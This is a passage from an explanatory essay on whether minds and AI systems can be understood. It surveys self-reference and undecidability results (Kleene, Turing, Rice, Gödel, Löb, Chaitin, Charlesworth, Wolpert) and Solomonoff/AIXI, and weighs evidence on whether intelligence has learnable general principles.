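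After more than 70 years of psychiatric drugs, the best-known "smart drugs" move an average person up only a few percentile points. This is weak evidence that trial and error can't improve minds, because hardly anyone was selecting drugs for intelligence, and trials on people are slow. Drugs also may not be able to do much for a healthy brain. They change the chemistry of many cells at once but can't rewire them one by one, and evolution has probably set most of that chemistry fairly well already. Evolution and gradient descent can change the connections, and both have produced very large gains. Drugs show that people can repair a mind they don't understand, but evolution and training are better precedents for making one much more capable.

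### Which methods can go on indefinitely

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) examines the argument that machines smarter than people will design still smarter ones. Chalmers uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Getting from human-level AI to AI+ requires an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved to yield more intelligent systems. A method that produces human-level minds may not be extendible.

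People can already make human-level minds reliably by having children. Chalmers points out that this method can't obviously be extended to make cleverer minds, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. According to a report in The New Atlantis of one of his talks, he said the same of brain emulation and thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route. A perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original, and a better scanner won't change that. With simulated evolution, more computing power allows more generations, and the process doesn't need a clever starting system or a clever designer.

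Evolution can keep improving a system only while better versions score higher on the test. Thompson ran his experiment for nearly 1,000 generations after his circuit had become perfect at distinguishing the tones, and he saw no further change. No change could raise the score, even though the circuit hadn't reached the limit of what the chip could do.

Some tests get harder as the system improves. Programs that learn chess and Go by playing against themselves always have an opponent as good as they are, and they now play far better than the best humans, though people designed the learning method. A computer can also check a mathematical proof that no person could have found. In subjects like these, people can keep improving a system without understanding how it works or being able to do what it does.

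It's much harder when the score comes from human judgement. The agents that predicted which papers a conference would accept were scored on how often they matched its reviewers' decisions, so an agent with better judgement than the reviewers would score less than the 100 per cent it would get by matching them every time.

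## What the theorems on self-reference and complexity prove

Trial and error can produce minds that nobody understands, but that doesn't show they are impossible to understand. People who want to prove such a limit often turn to logic and computer science, as Hayek did when he compared his argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Hardly anyone disputes the theorems, but people disagree about whether they have much to do with understanding minds.

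### Programs that contain their own description

A regress like Hayek's seems to rule out any system that contains a full description of itself. But this two-line program, in the programming language Python, contains one and prints it:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (%r) where the template itself should go. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is identical to the two lines above. Von Neumann's machine avoided the regress in the same way, by using one description twice.

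In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can do much more than print their own text. Let g(p, y) be any calculation on the text of a program p and an input y. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program e that, given y, calculates g(e, y). In other words, e applies the calculation to its own text. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any program p, let D(p) be the program "given y, run p on the pair (p, y)". Writing D(p) only takes copying the text of p into a template.
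2. Let P be the program that, given a pair (q, y), calculates g(D(q), y).
3. Let e be D(P). Given y, e runs P on the pair (P, y), which calculates g(D(P), y). Since D(P) is e, this is g(e, y).

If g counts characters, e reports its own length. If g is the best interpretability software anyone ever writes, e runs that software on itself. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the software will find anything useful, and the description covers only the program, not everything in the computer's memory while it runs. But the theorem does show that a system can have a complete description of its own program and compute with it, so an argument for the self-understanding limit has to identify an obstacle other than lack of access to that description.

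In *Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?*, Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas (2021) claim that brains can handle self-reference and ordinary computers can't. Their example is the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it's true and true if it's false. They suggest that a brain switches between the two answers over time until something else interrupts it. But a program can also switch between two answers, detect the repetition and stop. Their own model of the brain is a network of units with finitely many states that change by fixed rules, so a computer can simulate it.

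### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell which will happen for every program and input. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a program called CheckMate to explain the idea. Suppose there were a program, Check, that always gave the right answer. Then anyone could write CheckMate, which does the following:

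1. Run Check on CheckMate's own text.
2. If Check answers "halts", loop forever.
3. If Check answers "doesn't halt", halt.

Whatever Check answers about CheckMate is wrong, so there can be no such program as Check.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument, because of what it looks like in a table. Suppose the rows are programs and the columns are the texts we feed them:

| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
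|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | **halts** | runs forever | halts |
| **B** | halts | **runs forever** | runs forever |
| **C** | runs forever | runs forever | **halts** |

A program that did the opposite of each entry on the diagonal would run forever on A's text, halt on B's and run forever on C's. It can't be any of these three, because it differs from A in the first column, from B in the second and from C in the third. This program is never in the table, however long the table gets. But if Check existed, the program would be easy to write, so a table of all programs would have to include it.

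This result applies to an interpreter however capable it is. A better checker may be able to work out what CheckMate does, but someone can write a new CheckMate that the better checker fails on. Even a simple program can be hard to predict. Charlesworth describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for positive whole numbers satisfying aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n above 2, and halts if it finds any. Anyone can follow each line, but knowing that the program never halts means knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. So someone can fully understand how a program works and still be unable to predict what it will do.

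Turing's theorem shows that no single method can determine for every program whether it halts, but it doesn't rule out answers for particular programs. Charlesworth mentions software from a team coordinated by Microsoft Research that proves some real operating system programs halt. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory and no new input has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it's still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. This is little practical help, since even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. For many programs, though, halting is not in doubt. A language model, for example, does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, so it's bound to finish the next one.

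### Rice's theorem

We usually want to know more about an AI system than whether it will stop. For example, we might want a detector that tells us whether a program would ever print the word "attack". To see why no detector can be right about every program, take any program P and input x, and build a new program Q that does two things:

1. Run P on x, without showing the output.
2. Print "attack".

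Q prints "attack" only if P halts on x. A perfect detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that the same argument applies to every property of a program's input-output behaviour, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. We replace step 2 with any program that has the property. This works if a program that never responds lacks the property. If such a program has it, we test for the opposite property instead. So no program can sort all possible AI systems into those that would ever do something harmful and those that wouldn't, however we define harm.

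Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, cites theorems from 2002 showing that important questions are undecidable even for languages in which nobody can write an infinite loop. But a neural network with a fixed maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle we could test them all. In practice there are far too many. A network that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs.

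Rice's theorem still leaves a lot that interpreters can do. They can answer questions about a program's text, such as its length, and about what the program does in its first million steps. They can also build a detector that sometimes answers "unsure", and a cautious user could refuse to run any program that gets this answer. Most importantly, they don't have to interpret every possible program. Kantamneni and Tegmark found out how GPT-J adds without a method that works on all software.

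### Gödel's second theorem

The theorems of Turing and Rice hold however strong the interpreter is. A stronger system can overcome the limit in Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so that theorem is closer to the idea that an interpreter must be more capable than the mind it interprets.

A theory, in this context, is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In 1931 Gödel showed that if a theory T is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, it can't prove its own consistency. The proof goes roughly like this:

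1. Build a sentence G that means "T has no proof of this sentence". Gödel did this by turning sentences and proofs into numbers, with a trick much like the one in the two-line program.
2. Suppose T proves G. T can check proofs, so it also proves that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if T is consistent, then G".
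4. If T also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G, which step 2 ruled out.

A stronger theory can prove the consistency of a theory that can't prove its own. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, which is strong enough for almost all of modern mathematics, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the stronger theory doesn't have to be much more complex. If we add the single axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to Peano arithmetic, the new theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent in one line, though it can't prove its own consistency.

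Two consistent theories to which Gödel's theorem applies can't each prove the other consistent. Suppose T proves that U is consistent, and U proves that T is. The following argument can then be carried out in T. If T were inconsistent, there would be a proof of a contradiction in T, so U would prove that T is inconsistent. But U also proves that T is consistent, so U would itself be inconsistent. Since T proves that U is consistent, T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that.

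### Löb's theorem and trusting a successor

In 1955 Martin Löb answered a related question, about when a theory can prove that its own proofs are correct. He showed that a theory T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T already proves P. Suppose T proves this conditional, and let T* be T with "not P" added. Then T* proves that T doesn't prove P. This is equivalent to saying that adding "not P" to T causes no contradiction, so T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T* must be inconsistent. Since "not P" can only contradict T if T proves P, T proves P.

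A theory therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described how this could cause trouble for an AI system that designs its own successor, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the system acts only when it has proved in a theory T that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that would follow the same rule with the same theory. The natural argument for building the successor is that it will act only if T proves the action safe, so every action it takes will be safe. The last step needs "if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe. The system would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which defeats much of the purpose of building a successor.

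One way around it is to give the successor a weaker theory. A system with theory T₁₀, which has an axiom stating that T₉ proves only truths, can approve a successor that uses T₉. That successor can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. But each generation has a weaker theory than the last, and the tenth successor, which uses T₀, can't approve a successor of its own.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, as long as it describes them with some margin of error, which can be arbitrarily small. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually comes to trust its own future judgements. The method's guarantees apply in the long run, so they don't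 show how far to trust it at a particular time.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the obstacle by testing each new agent instead of proving anything about it. People do the same when they judge a colleague by her work. Testing gives no guarantee, and the colleague might still make a bad mistake tomorrow.

### Consistency and understanding

Understanding a theory is different from proving it consistent. Students can learn the axioms of Peano arithmetic in an afternoon, and the theory can describe its own axioms and check its own proofs. Given any finite selection of its infinitely many axioms, it can prove that selection consistent. But it can't prove that the axioms as a whole never lead to a contradiction. Similarly, an engineer might know what every part of an AI system does and still be unable to prove that the system will never contradict itself.

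A theory's proof of its own consistency would give us no more reason to trust the theory, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent.

The theorems are more relevant if understanding a mind includes being able to certify that its reasoning is sound, which some people want from AI interpretability. Gödel's and Löb's theorems mean that a formal system needs outside help to certify itself or an equal. But that help can be a single extra axiom. We would still need a reason to believe the axiom, and hearing it from a much more capable interpreter wouldn't give us one.

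### Chaitin's bound

In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved a limit on what a theory can prove about complexity, where an object's complexity is the length of its shortest full description. For every theory that proves only true statements about complexity, there's a number L such that the theory can't prove that any specific object has a complexity above L. Almost all objects do have a complexity above L, because only finitely many descriptions have length L or less.

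Suppose a theory could prove that a specific object has a complexity above 20,000 bits. We could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in the theory until it finds one that some object has a complexity above 20,000 bits, and prints that object. If the theory and the rules for checking proofs take 10,000 bits to write down, and the number 20,000 takes about 15 more, the program is about 10,015 bits long. It would fully describe an object that has no description of 20,000 bits or less, which is a contradiction.

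This gives only limited support to the view that minds are too complex to understand. We can prove that a brain is compressible by finding a short description of it, but past a certain level of complexity, nobody can prove that no shorter description exists. Pessimists therefore can't use complexity to prove that a particular mind is beyond understanding, though optimists can't be sure that a shorter description exists either.

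Maguire and Maguire (2011), in *Understanding the complexity of the mind*, treat understanding as compression. By their standard, Kepler's account of the planets is better than Ptolemy's because it replaces a convoluted set of circles with three laws. They suggest that the mind may be a "deep" object, with patterns that no finite effort can exhaust, so that each new theory takes more effort and explains less. They cite Gödel and Turing in support but rightly call their wider conclusion speculation. Chaitin's bound means we can't always prove that we have found the shortest theory, but this is true of planets as well as minds, and astronomers still understand orbits.

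A long enough row of light switches has more possible states than any brain, yet anyone can understand it, so a large number of possible states doesn't by itself show that a system is beyond human understanding. This is a problem for Yampolskiy's cruder argument from size, which is that some minds have far more possible states than a human mind, so by the pigeonhole principle no human could fully understand them.

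### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's work proves that minds aren't machines. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) presents this as the most mathematically rigorous argument against computational theories of mind. Suppose Lucas's mathematical reasoning is equivalent to a theory T. If T is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence G. But Lucas can see that G is true, so he can do something T can't. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994 and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. If he's right, nobody could emulate a brain on an ordinary computer.

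The usual objection is that Lucas can see that G is true only if he can see that T is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960 that a person can prove only "if T is consistent, then G", which T can prove too. If T were a program with a billion lines, Lucas couldn't tell whether it was consistent just by looking at it.

People also contradict themselves. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. Charlesworth points out that Turing, Gödel and Einstein made mathematical errors in their research. A standard formal theory with one contradiction proves everything, including 0 = 1, but people don't start believing everything when they make a mistake. So human reasoning probably isn't much like a formal theory.

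Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that what matters is what they would accept in principle. This makes the argument stronger, but it replaces real people with idealised ones. We would then have to know that the idealised mathematicians never accept anything false, and it's hard to see how anyone could know that.

There are also sentences that other people can consistently assert but Lucas can't. C. H. Whiteley's example is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it's true, but that doesn't make their minds superior to his.

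### Benacerraf's reply and machines that know their own program

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from Lucas's argument, that we may be machines but can't find out which ones. If I knew my own program and also knew that everything I can prove is true, I would know that the program never proves a contradiction, and Gödel's theorem rules that out. Gödel had reached a similar conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind goes far beyond any finite machine or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations can never be solved.

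Benacerraf's conclusion sounds like the self-understanding limit, but it depends on the machine knowing that it is always right. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, studied idealised machines that know arithmetic and everything that follows from what they know. The logician William Reinhardt had proved that such a machine can't know both its exact program and that it is always right. Timothy Carlson had shown that it can know that it is always right and that it has some program, without knowing which. Alexander built a machine that knows its exact program and is always right, but doesn't know that it is always right.

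Alexander's construction starts with a theory for each number n, containing the axiom "I am machine number n". A computer can list everything that follows from each theory. By Kleene's theorem, there is some n for which machine number n lists exactly what follows from the theory for n, so that theory's axiom is true.

This trade-off is a good one for people. A neuroscientist who discovered the exact program of her own brain would only have to stop being certain that she never makes mistakes, and that certainty was unjustified anyway.

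Alexander also describes groups of ranked machines. In one group, every machine knows the program of every other machine, including those above it, but knows the truthfulness only of those below it. The lowest machine therefore has a full description of the highest but no guarantee that the highest is right.

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander ranks idealized machines by their knowledge of ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. A machine's level depends on which ordinals it can recognise from programs that describe them. If machine A knows machine B's program and knows that B is always truthful, A can combine all the ordinals that B recognises into one at least as large as each of them, and then add 1, so A must be at a higher level than B.

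A's advantage depends on knowing that B is never wrong. Without that knowledge, even a lower-ranked machine can know B's whole program, so the results don't prove that an interpreter must be more intelligent than its subject. These machines also know every consequence of what they know, however hard it is to find, so the results don't show how difficult it would be for a real interpreter to learn anything from the program.

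### Wolpert's inference devices

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved limits on prediction that don't depend on logic, computing power or the laws of physics. He defined an inference device as anything that someone can set up to consider a question and that then answers yes or no, such as a computer, a person, or an astronomer with a telescope. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some set-up makes the device answer correctly whether that is the actual value.

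No device can infer everything. For example, a device can't correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?" Answering yes would be wrong because the device didn't answer no, and answering no would be wrong because it did.

Wolpert also proved that two devices can't each infer the other's answers if people can set them up independently. If device A is asked "Will B answer yes?" and device B is asked "Will A answer no?", A is right only if their answers match, and B is right only if they differ. They can't both be right, even with unlimited time and a perfect theory of each other.

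This limits how well equals can predict each other. Two neuroscientists could understand each other's brains completely and still fail at this pair of questions, and they could easily explain why. Greater capability doesn't always help, because even a toy with one switch can prove the world's best predictor wrong if it reads the prediction and then does the opposite.

### Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem

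Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist, wanted a theorem about self-understanding that would apply to people who make mistakes. He published his Comprehensibility Theorem in 2006 and explained it at more length in 2014. Roughly, if an agent can prove certain things about how correct a program is, the agent can also prove that the program lacks the agent's ability to solve halting problems.

He had to define everything carefully, because informal arguments about what people can prove easily lead to contradictions. One example is the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true". If it were false, some human could correctly prove it, which would make it true. So it must be true. But that argument looks like a human proof of the sentence, which would make it false.

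Charlesworth uses these definitions:

- An agent A is any function from natural numbers to natural numbers, which doesn't have to be defined for every input. The numbers stand for questions and answers. An agent can represent a person, a team or a computer. It gets no outside help, and only its first answer to each question counts.
- A decision system S is a program that takes halting problems as input. Whenever it gives an output, the output is an attempt to answer the problem, which may be wrong.
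- An adequate formal system F is the theory in which the agent writes its proofs. It includes Peano arithmetic, proves only true statements of arithmetic, and has some extra axioms about programs like CheckMate.

The theorem assumes that A can do four things. For every program P, A can prove whether S gives a wrong answer about P. If F can prove what S answers about P, A can produce such a proof. A can also prove that every output of S is an attempt to answer the halting problem it was given. A can take up to three more simple logical steps from these results. The theorem allows A to be wrong about everything else.

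The proof uses a version of CheckMate that does the opposite of whatever S predicts it will do, and runs forever if S never answers. S therefore can't give a right answer about CheckMate. If S gives a wrong answer, A can prove that it is wrong and give the opposite answer. If S never answers, CheckMate runs forever, and A can prove this. In both cases, A solves a halting problem that S doesn't.

If S is a perfect simulation of A, then A can't solve a halting problem that S fails to solve, so A can't have met all four assumptions. Charlesworth connects this to understanding through the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that we don't really understand something until we can teach it to a computer. He bases what he calls Knuth's Thesis on this remark. The thesis is that fully understanding something in the physical world requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about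 a program that accurately simulates it. If the thesis is true, no agent can fully understand itself in this sense. Charlesworth takes no position on whether it is.

The weak point is the first assumption, which demands far more than understanding normally does. Suppose S answers that the program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem never halts. To prove this answer correct, A has to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A must also prove every other claim S makes about halting. Understanding how someone thinks doesn't normally require checking all her beliefs. We can know why a friend believes a conjecture without being able to prove it.

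Charlesworth's later COAT Theorem needs fewer assumptions. For any agent, either no computer can accurately simulate the agent's answers, or the agent can't correctly answer a particular halting problem, which a computer can construct from the simulation. The theorem shows little about what is special about minds, because it applies not only to people but also, as Charlesworth notes, to a rock, which never answers anything.

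The COAT Theorem also applies to teams. No fixed group of people can fully master software that accurately simulates the whole group, even if the group includes a computer to do the tedious work. But someone outside the group might be able to answer the question that the group can't. If she joins, there is a different question that the larger group can't answer, but that question doesn't matter for understanding the original group. The same goes for a scientist who studies an earlier copy of herself.

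A system that can't answer one contrived question about its own behaviour may still be able to explain most of its other decisions. Yampolskiy is therefore wrong to conclude from Charlesworth's theorem that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself.

The blind spot may be part of a larger limit, which is the best reason to take it seriously. Gödel's first unprovable sentences also looked contrived, and for years most mathematicians thought they had little to do with ordinary mathematics. Logicians later found more natural examples, such as Goodstein's theorem about sequences of whole numbers, which can be stated but not proved in Peano arithmetic. Charlesworth says how far his limit extends is an open question. A similar result about ordinary questions, such as why a person chose one job over another, would be much better evidence for the self-understanding limit.

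### The theorems compared

The last column shows whether a stronger interpreter, or one outside the system, can avoid each theorem's limit. None of the theorems limits explanation directly, though Charlesworth's would if Knuth's Thesis were true.

| Theorem | Self, equals or all systems | What it limits | Can another interpreter get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene's recursion theorem | Self | Nothing: a program can use its own full description | No limit to get round |
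| Halting problem | All | Prediction: no method works for every program | No |
| Rice's theorem | All | Prediction: no method detects a behaviour in every program | No |
| Gödel's second theorem | Self and equals | Proof of consistency | Yes, with stronger axioms |
| Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle | Self and equals | Proof that one's own kind of reasoning is sound | Yes, with stronger axioms |
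| Chaitin's bound | All | Proof that an object has no short description | Stronger axioms can raise the bound but not remove it |
| Reinhardt's result on knowing one's own program | Self | Proof: knowing both one's exact program and one's own truthfulness | Yes |
| Wolpert's limits | Self, and any two independent devices | Prediction | Sometimes: one device may predict the other, but not both ways |
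| Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem | Self | Proof of whether each of one's own answers is right | Not ruled out |
| Charlesworth's COAT Theorem | Self | Prediction: a correct answer to one particular halting problem | Yes, for that problem |

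## Whether intelligence has general principles that humans can learn

The evidence on whether minds work by simple rules comes from AI research, animals and the brain, since none of the theorems answers that question. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as orbits follow from Newton's laws, or are a collection of solutions to special cases. If there are principles and people can learn them, people can achieve what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, even for minds whose details nobody could ever go through.

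The AI pioneer John McCarthy expected intelligence to have general principles. He joked that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, and that the breakthroughs would have to come before the project. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead expected a collection of special cases, and compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with separate tools for the different problems our ancestors faced.

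### A theory of intelligence that no computer can run

One piece of evidence that intelligence has simple principles is that a universal learning algorithm fits in 100 lines of Python. With unlimited computing power and enough data, it would predict any source of data at least as well as any other program could. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. His method gives a weight to every program that could have produced the data so far, and the weight halves with each extra bit of the program's length. To predict what comes next, it adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible outcome.

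Suppose there were only three programs:

- A 3-bit program prints 1 forever. Its weight is 1/8.
- A 5-bit program prints 10 over and over. Its weight is 1/32.
- A 7-bit program prints 1101 over and over. Its weight is 1/128.

The first digit is 1, which fits all three programs. Their weights are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, and the first and third print 1 next, so the method gives another 1 a probability of 17/21, or 81 per cent. If the next digit is 1, the 5-bit program drops out, and the probability of a third 1 rises to 16/17, or 94 per cent. If the third digit is 0, only the 7-bit program is left and the method makes no more mistakes.

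A standard way to score a predictor is to add a loss of log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. A fifty-fifty guess adds 1 bit. In the example, the predictor loses 0.3 bits on the second digit, 4.1 on the third, and none afterwards. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that the total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than if the predictor had used the right program from the start, where w is that program's weight. For the 7-bit program the limit is 7 bits, however long the sequence runs.

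This result supports a preference for simplicity less than it seems to, because the proof works for any positive weights. Someone who gave the 7-bit program the largest weight would learn 1101 sooner and the other patterns later, with the same kind of guarantee. Sterkenburg therefore criticizes the claim that Solomonoff's method justifies Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simple hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says the method covers essentially any conceivable natural environment, since every physical system we know of follows computable rules. Sterkenburg thinks it's hard to judge whether nature as a whole follows such rules.

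Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. In his model, AIXI, each program q is a possible world that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. Roughly,

value of an action = the sum, over every q that fits the past, of 2^(−length of q) × the future reward in q.

Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers, once, and only two worlds fit what it has seen. In the 3-bit world, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the 5-bit world, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 10. The left lever's expected value is 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 and the right lever's is 1/32 × 10 ≈ 0.31, so AIXI pulls the right lever, although it will probably get nothing. If it had many pulls ahead, the calculation would also include the benefit of finding out which world it's in.

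The full equation for AIXI fits on one line. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a mathematical solution to the problem of AI, but more a definition than an algorithm. No computer can run it exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs and solve the halting problem.

Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that no simple predictor that a computer can run is anywhere near universal. As with CheckMate, a program that does the opposite of each prediction can defeat any predictor that a computer can run, and the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every pattern with a description of up to a million bits needs a description of about a million bits itself, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Legg also shows that, beyond a certain level of power, no one can prove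 that a particular predictor is that powerful, a result related to Chaitin's bound.

A simple predictor can learn some patterns far more complex than itself. If a sequence repeats the same million random digits forever, a short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict it perfectly. So simple principles of learning might be enough for our world, if it has the right kinds of pattern.

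AIXI explains how evidence should shift belief between hypotheses and when it's worth giving up a reward to learn more. This is an explanation at Marr's top level, which covers what an intelligent system computes and why. It doesn't explain how a brain or a language model gets a decent answer in a second, and Salamon and colleagues concede that it doesn't show whether efficient general algorithms exist. The same goes for another of Hutter's algorithms, which solves any well-defined problem in at most five times the shortest provable running time, plus a constant far too large to be practical.

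### No free lunch

Two further results in the 2010 paper suggest limits on general intelligence. There are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. Someone who sees 1, 1 and predicts another 1 is right about 111 and wrong about 110. Any rule for predicting the last digit from the first two is right for exactly four of the eight, so if every sequence is equally likely, no rule does better than another. The "no free lunch" theorems extend this to learning in general, where one method can beat another only if it better suits the world it's used in.

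Salamon and colleagues conclude from this that intelligence can be general only because the world is regular. If a general ability helps with many learning tasks, those tasks must have something in common that the ability can use.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that sounds and images have structure at several scales, and that word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common word appears roughly a tenth as often as the most common one. They think shared patterns like these partly explain why one kind of network can learn such different subjects.

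The other result is Blum's speedup theorem, from 1967, best known for showing that some problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves them there is a much faster one. Salamon and colleagues take a different lesson from Blum's work, that no general procedure can speed up computations without limit. They suggest that for some physical processes, the quickest way to find out what happens may be to let it happen, which Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. The step from the theorem to physics is not rigorous, but even if it's right, it only means that no intelligence can predict everything. A theory of intelligence could still explain how minds make the predictions they do.

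### What animals suggest

If intelligence rests on general principles, evolution should be able to make a smarter animal by adding more of the same brain tissue, as engineers make a faster parallel computer by adding more of the same circuits. If it rests on special cases, more tissue shouldn't help much. Salamon and colleagues compare an intelligence built from special cases to a phone book, where no simple edit to the first half will produce the numbers in the second half.

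Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) puts the correlation in humans at about 0.2, so brain size accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Differences in intelligence between species are larger, and seem to depend quite directly on how many neurons an animal has. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, about the same as the correlation between the strength of a person's left and right hands.

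In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) gives a good reason to discount evidence from differences within a species. Suppose an eye needs five genes and each is present in 20 per cent of a population. Only 0.2⁵ of the animals, or 1 in 3,125, would have a complete eye, so selection would rarely have one to favour. Complex organs can evolve only if nearly every member of the species has nearly all the parts. The differences that make one person a bit cleverer than another are therefore small variations on machinery that everyone shares, and studying them may reveal very little about that machinery.

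Complex learning has also evolved several times. Octopuses and their relatives have it, as do crows, parrots, elephants and primates, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was something like a flatworm. So complex learning seems to evolve fairly easily once an animal has a simple nervous system. The nervous system itself may have been extremely unlikely to evolve. Our existence doesn't show otherwise, because we could only observe a history in which it did.

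Something can be easy to evolve and hard to understand, as Thompson's circuit was. The repeated evolution of intelligence shows that blind search can find it, but is weaker evidence that people can learn its principles, or that there are few of them.

Other evidence in the 2010 paper is mixed. People are very good at seeing and bad at long sums in their heads, which suggests that the mind uses specialised tools. But people can use old tools for new jobs, as when they picture an abstract idea, so a large enough set of specialised tools might add up to something like general intelligence. Human culture has advanced through general ideas such as the scientific method, and through specific ones such as potato farming and Arabic numerals. AI had gained both from general tools for reasoning about probabilities and from one-off tricks such as Google's method for ranking web pages. Salamon and colleagues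 concluded only that the evidence "weakly" favoured intelligible intelligence, and called it extremely preliminary.

### How the forecasts have turned out

They cared about the question because the answer affects what to expect from AI, and they made forecasts for each answer. The forecasts are about human-level AI. People still disagree about whether anyone has built it, so the last column is provisional.

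| | If intelligence has simple principles | If it is a heap of special cases | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of progress** | A conceptual breakthrough | More hardware, or an accumulation of tricks | Mostly more computing and data, with a few general methods |
| **Warning** | Little | More, because progress is gradual | Average error has fallen steadily as models have grown |
| **Role of neuroscience** | Researchers see why the brain works and build AI before they can emulate a brain | Researchers copy the brain's rules of thumb | Capable AI came before brain emulation, but nobody had found out how the brain works |
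| **AI designing better AI** | A large advantage over people, so perhaps sudden growth | Gradual growth | Unsettled |
| **Safety** | Transparent designs that people can show to be safe | Black boxes too complicated for proofs | Black boxes |

The methods of machine learning are general and people can learn them in a university course, as the first column would suggest, but the systems they produce are black boxes, so neither column describes what happened. Salamon and colleagues treated a simple method and a transparent machine as going together, but machine learning has produced the first without the second.

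### Fire and embers

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that intelligence has principles people can learn. They begin with the physicist Lord Kelvin, who said in 1903 that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond chemistry and physics, and was wrong. They think people often assume that what nobody understands yet can never be understood. They say it is less humble than it sounds to claim that scientists a million years from now will know little more about intelligence than we do.

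They also argue that repetition is a clue to an underlying principle. People who knew no chemistry could still see that fire burned in much the same way in many places, which suggested that there was one thing to understand. Last week's winning lottery numbers offer no such clue. Intelligence is more like fire, because roughly the same genes that built brains able to chip handaxes also built brains that invented farming and nuclear reactors. If people had needed a special brain area to build reactors, as bees have brains specialised for building hives, there might be no deep principles to find.

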